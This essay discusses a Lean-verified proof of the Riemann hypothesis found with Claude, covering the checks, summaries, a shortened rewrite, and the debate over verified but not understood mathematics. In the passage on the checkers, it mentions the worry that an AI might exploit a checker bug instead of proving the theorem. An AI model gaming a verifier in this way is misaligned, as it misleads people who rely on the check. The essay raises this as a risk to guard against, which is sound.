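Physicists could run this trial because software can confirm that a design works before anyone can say why. Mathematicians now face the same situation on a much larger scale. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Computers have checked every step, but no one can yet explain the whole argument.

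### The hypothesis and the proof

Bernhard Riemann put forward his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts out as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that this limits, as tightly as possible, how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is the standard estimate of it, one precise version is

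|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ √x ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than 1.1 million. (It is actually off by about 38,000.)

Instead of a paper, Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages full-time, at ten minutes a page, would take about 21 years.

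### What the machine checks established

The people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it passed four tests:

1. The formal statement in Mathlib says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
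3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several checkers by other programmers.

The fourth test needed several checkers because any one of them might have a bug. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the programmer Joachim Breitner recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had just written a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept false proofs. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that another checker finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

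No program can do all of the first test, because a person who knows number theory has to read the Lean definitions and decide whether they correctly express the intended concepts. So even verification depends on some human understanding of the statement, though not of its proof.

Sutherland and the number theorist Michael Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run their checks. Rubinstein describes his in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Nobody has to trust Claude about the results, because the checkers are ordinary programs and Rubinstein published his scripts so that other people could repeat the checks.

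### What mathematicians have learned so far

Shortly after the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them and put this proof last. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), he writes that the proof seems to use the full power of some of the most advanced modern number theory and will take some time to digest.

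Mathematicians do have an outline. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts:

1. A hard estimate puts an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The limit holds at every point between Y and Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as you like.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above ½, these sums would have to break the limit. So it has no such zero.
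3. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line with real part ½. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left, so they all lie on it.

Someone who knows only the outline can answer a few what-if questions. For example, if the estimate held only with a weaker limit, the argument would not rule out zeros slightly to the right of the line. But nearly all the difficulty is in the estimate, and the outline doesn't explain why the estimate is true.

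With help from Claude and two other AI systems, Rubinstein produced a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The guide derives the hypothesis from a central inequality, reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions in the language of classical number theory, and works through the simplest case in full. It doesn't prove any of the assumptions outright, so a reader can learn what follows from them but not yet why they hold.

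Other volunteers have drawn maps of the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* uses a program to guess which area of mathematics each file belongs to, and the guesses match a language model's about half the time. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, measures how widely the proof ranges across fields. He writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. We learn a little from this, because many people had expected a proof to require some deep new insight. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths) reports that hundreds of mathematicians went to hear Thorne talk about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December. Alpöge has said that he hadn't mastered much of the surrounding mathematics when he released the proof, and that he intends to learn it and explain it.

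A guide to a correct proof can still be wrong, because Lean checks only the code. According to a paper Torres describes, the written proof and the Lean proof of an earlier OpenAI result about fluid flow didn't correspond. Readers of Rubinstein's guide therefore have to check its explanations for themselves, even though they know the theorem is true.

### What the shorter version gained

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use. According to a report for the Chinese technology site QbitAI by Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, this could remove at most about 8 per cent of the code, and what was left never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, including many established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. An expert who already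 knows those theories can skip much of the code, but the final argument alone is still more than a million lines.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original's length. Rubinstein checked it and found no errors.

The shorter version is much easier to work with. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, but the new one takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of memory. More mathematicians can now change part of the proof and see what breaks. A small team cut most of the original's length within five days, which also shows that most of that length had little to do with how hard the ideas were.

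The gain in understanding is harder to see. Sernau's team released two editions, and the one written for human readers has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. It has a clearer structure and a good deal of explanation, whereas only one file in the original contained any comments. This is what we would expect from the distinction Gauderis and colleagues draw between the effort of stating something and the effort of interpreting it, because the compact edition is shorter but harder to interpret.

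Jay estimates that 76,000 lines would take fewer than 1,300 pages to write as readable mathematics. The estimate assumes that each line would need as much explanation as a line of the original, but code written to be as short as possible probably needs more. Nobody has written those pages, but the shorter proof is a better starting point for an explanation, much as a pruned network is easier to study than the full network.

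Other mathematicians would also benefit if the tools in the proof became part of Mathlib. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) notes that AI-written Lean proofs often don't follow the library's conventions, which makes even short, correct proofs hard to reuse in proving other theorems.

### The four-colour theorem and the point of a proof

Mathematicians had a milder version of this argument after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. Some said the computer had shown the theorem to be true without proving it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) explain in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that mathematicians accepted the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. A full formal verification came only in 2005, according to *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.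 With the Riemann hypothesis, the formal verification came first, and people are still working out the proof's strategy.

The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, not when they fill a quota of theorems. Tao quotes him with approval in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), where he warned, three months before Alpöge's announcement, that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Tao thinks that besides a verified proof, a result needs a clear exposition, and that other mathematicians need to absorb it and eventually give it "its right proof rather than its first proof".

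Not everyone puts understanding first. Thomas Hales, who used computers heavily in his proof about the densest way to stack spheres, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. By that standard, Alpöge's proof is already a complete success.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go to the other extreme. They define a proof as something that people can share and understand, so they don't count the Lean code as one. This seems to be mostly a choice of words, because under either definition people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still want to know why.

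### Durable collective understanding

Heidari and Mohseni want all of science to keep track of this difference. They imagine an oracle much like Krenn and colleagues', which gives correct answers without reasons, and ask why people should still do science if they had one. They answer that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding". They define this as a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works, which its members show by being able to explain, predict and contest claims. It is collective because different people hold different parts of it, though, like Boyd, they insist that each part must be in somebody's head. It is durable because the community passes the ability on to new members.

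They then distinguish two kinds of finding. A verified finding is one whose correctness people have checked by methods their field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An understood finding is a verified one that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap:

- **Labelling.** When an AI found the result, the authors tell readers if there is a person who can explain why it is true.
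- **Dependence.** Researchers who build on a finding that nobody understands point this out.
- **Building understanding.** Explaining a verified finding counts as research, so funders pay for it and institutions give credit for it.
- **Priority.** This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect decisions about what people should pursue.

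The Riemann hypothesis would be near the top of the priority list because many theorems assume it or its generalisation. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast method for testing whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if the generalised hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalisation for a large family of similar functions, so the guarantee now holds. Under the dependence rule, anyone who relies on that guarantee would say that it depends on a theorem nobody can explain.

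In mathematics, such a notice would mainly show what still needs explaining, since a valid proof remains valid in a new setting. In medicine, it would also be a warning that a result may not apply to other patients. If a trial showed that a drug works in adults under 60 but nobody knew how it works, doctors would have little basis for predicting its effects in older people.

The labelling rule allows only a yes or no answer, but understanding comes in degrees. Mathematicians can explain the last two parts of Naskręcki's outline but not the first. A more useful label would list the parts people can explain and the assumptions they still take from the machine, as Rubinstein's guide does.

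These rules matter more as the number of results grows. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Tao expects AI-generated proofs to pile up faster than people can write them up, review them or work them into textbooks.

### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

Mathematicians had started to discuss rules like these before the Riemann proof. In June, a working group that grew out of a conference in Leiden published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) reports that about 3,000 people had signed it by August and that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The signatories value proofs for showing why a conclusion is true as well as making it certain, and they fear that automation could permanently destroy some of the field's understanding. They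 suggest that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central arguments in any result obtained by automated tools.

Alpöge's release does well on some of the declaration's standards and badly on others. Anyone can check the proof without access to Claude, which fits the demand that no one should need proprietary equipment to follow an argument. But it came without a paper, and as of 25 November it had no complete human explanation, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

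Timothy Gowers attended the Leiden conference but didn't sign. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that he shares the fear of losing a community of human experts, but sees no practical way to slow AI down. He proposes giving more credit to people who explain and connect machine results than to people who generate them. His proposal resembles Heidari and Mohseni's third rule and seems more practical than a ban, because mathematicians already decide whom to hire and promote.

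### Does science need people to understand it?

Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument that AI is better than people at every core task of science, and then consider objections. The most serious is that more people die when cures come later. If AI could find a treatment years before anyone understood it, waiting for an explanation would be cruel.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that patients don't have to wait for an explanation. Doctors used general anaesthetics for over a century without fully knowing how they worked, and they still use lithium this way. A treatment that does well in trials can go to patients with the label "verified but not understood" while researchers look for the explanation. Heidari and Mohseni also accept that in an extreme emergency, speed might come before understanding even in the research itself.

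This addresses the use of a cure but not how to spend research money. Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent on explaining one drug can't go towards finding another. Whether the explanation is worth the money depends on how often explanations prevent harm or lead to better drugs. That will differ between diseases, so a general principle about the aims of science can't settle the question.

Another objection is that reliability is enough, because we can trust a system that is nearly always right, just as we can trust Burge's mathematical genius. Heidari and Mohseni answer that reliability may give us knowledge, but that understanding is an aim of its own. Someone who thinks reliability is enough will deny this. Their practical argument is better. A system with a good record may fail in a new area or pursue the wrong goals, and people who understand the subject can notice this without relying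 entirely on the system.

That argument is weaker for the Riemann proof than for almost anything else in science. Nobody needs to trust Claude's record, because independent programs checked this proof. The case for understanding it has to rest on what people could do with the ideas. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) starts from situations like this, where people no longer need to check the machine's work. It argues that understanding still helps people decide what to do next and govern themselves, and that it satisfies their curiosity. Most number theorists would probably give curiosity as their first reason.

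Scientists have always relied on experts, and few physicists can derive every result that their instruments depend on. Heidari and Mohseni argue that this differs from relying on an AI's result that no human understands, because when a physicist relies on a specialist, someone in the community still understands the matter and can answer questions about it. People could ask the AI instead, and a good AI tutor might answer better than a busy specialist. But if people can follow and test its answers, they are starting to understand the result themselves, which is what Heidari and Mohseni want.

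The remaining possibility is to count AI systems as members of the scientific community, so that science would understand whatever they understood. Heidari and Mohseni say that even then, the systems' understanding wouldn't be human understanding, and that people can't contest or direct what they don't understand. They also point out that current systems can't lose their reputations or face sanctions for false claims, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

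The first half of this reply is true by definition and won't persuade anyone who cares about understanding in general. The second half is stronger because it gives a reason to care who has the understanding. It applies better to medicine or energy than to the zeros of the zeta function, which hardly affect a society's ability to govern itself.

### Whether AI help weakens the skills that checking needs

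People can be wrong about whether they understand a finding. In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI tools could give scientists illusions of understanding, so that they produced more while understanding less, and could draw them towards the questions and methods that suit AI. Someone who has read a fluent summary of the Riemann proof may well feel that she follows the proof, much as people feel that they know how a zipper works. Heidari and Mohseni would use existing university examinations and job talks to test whether a researcher can explain and defend the work without AI.

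There is some evidence that AI help can weaken the necessary skills. In one experiment that Heidari and Mohseni cite, people who learned to use an unfamiliar programming library with AI assistance later understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding errors in code than those who learned without it. They also didn't save a significant amount of time. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bastani and others in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted AI help. When they had to work alone in the exam, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without AI.

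The kind of help matters, however. Zhu and colleagues also cite a study by Kestin and others in which students learned more with a carefully structured AI tutor. Such a tutor can make students do the work that they could skip if an assistant supplied the answers.

All three studies tested people learning something new, so they don't show whether an experienced number theorist gets worse at judging proofs after years of working with AI. They are more relevant to Heidari and Mohseni's requirement of durability, because the next generation of experts will learn while AI can already do the exercises. Heidari and Mohseni recommend that young researchers work without AI until they are competent, but they also say AI can help people learn. The tutoring study suggests that a complete ban could deprive students of some good teaching.

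Tao offers an example of what a student might lose. As a young man he struggled through the papers of the mathematician Jean Bourgain, and he has published a page covered in notes he wrote in frustration. He says the struggle taught him how Bourgain thought, and he worries that AI could write proofs so smoothly that readers won't notice which steps are hard. This is one very gifted reader's experience, but teachers could test the idea by giving one group of students a rough version of a proof and another group a polished version, then seeing which group can prove the next theorem.
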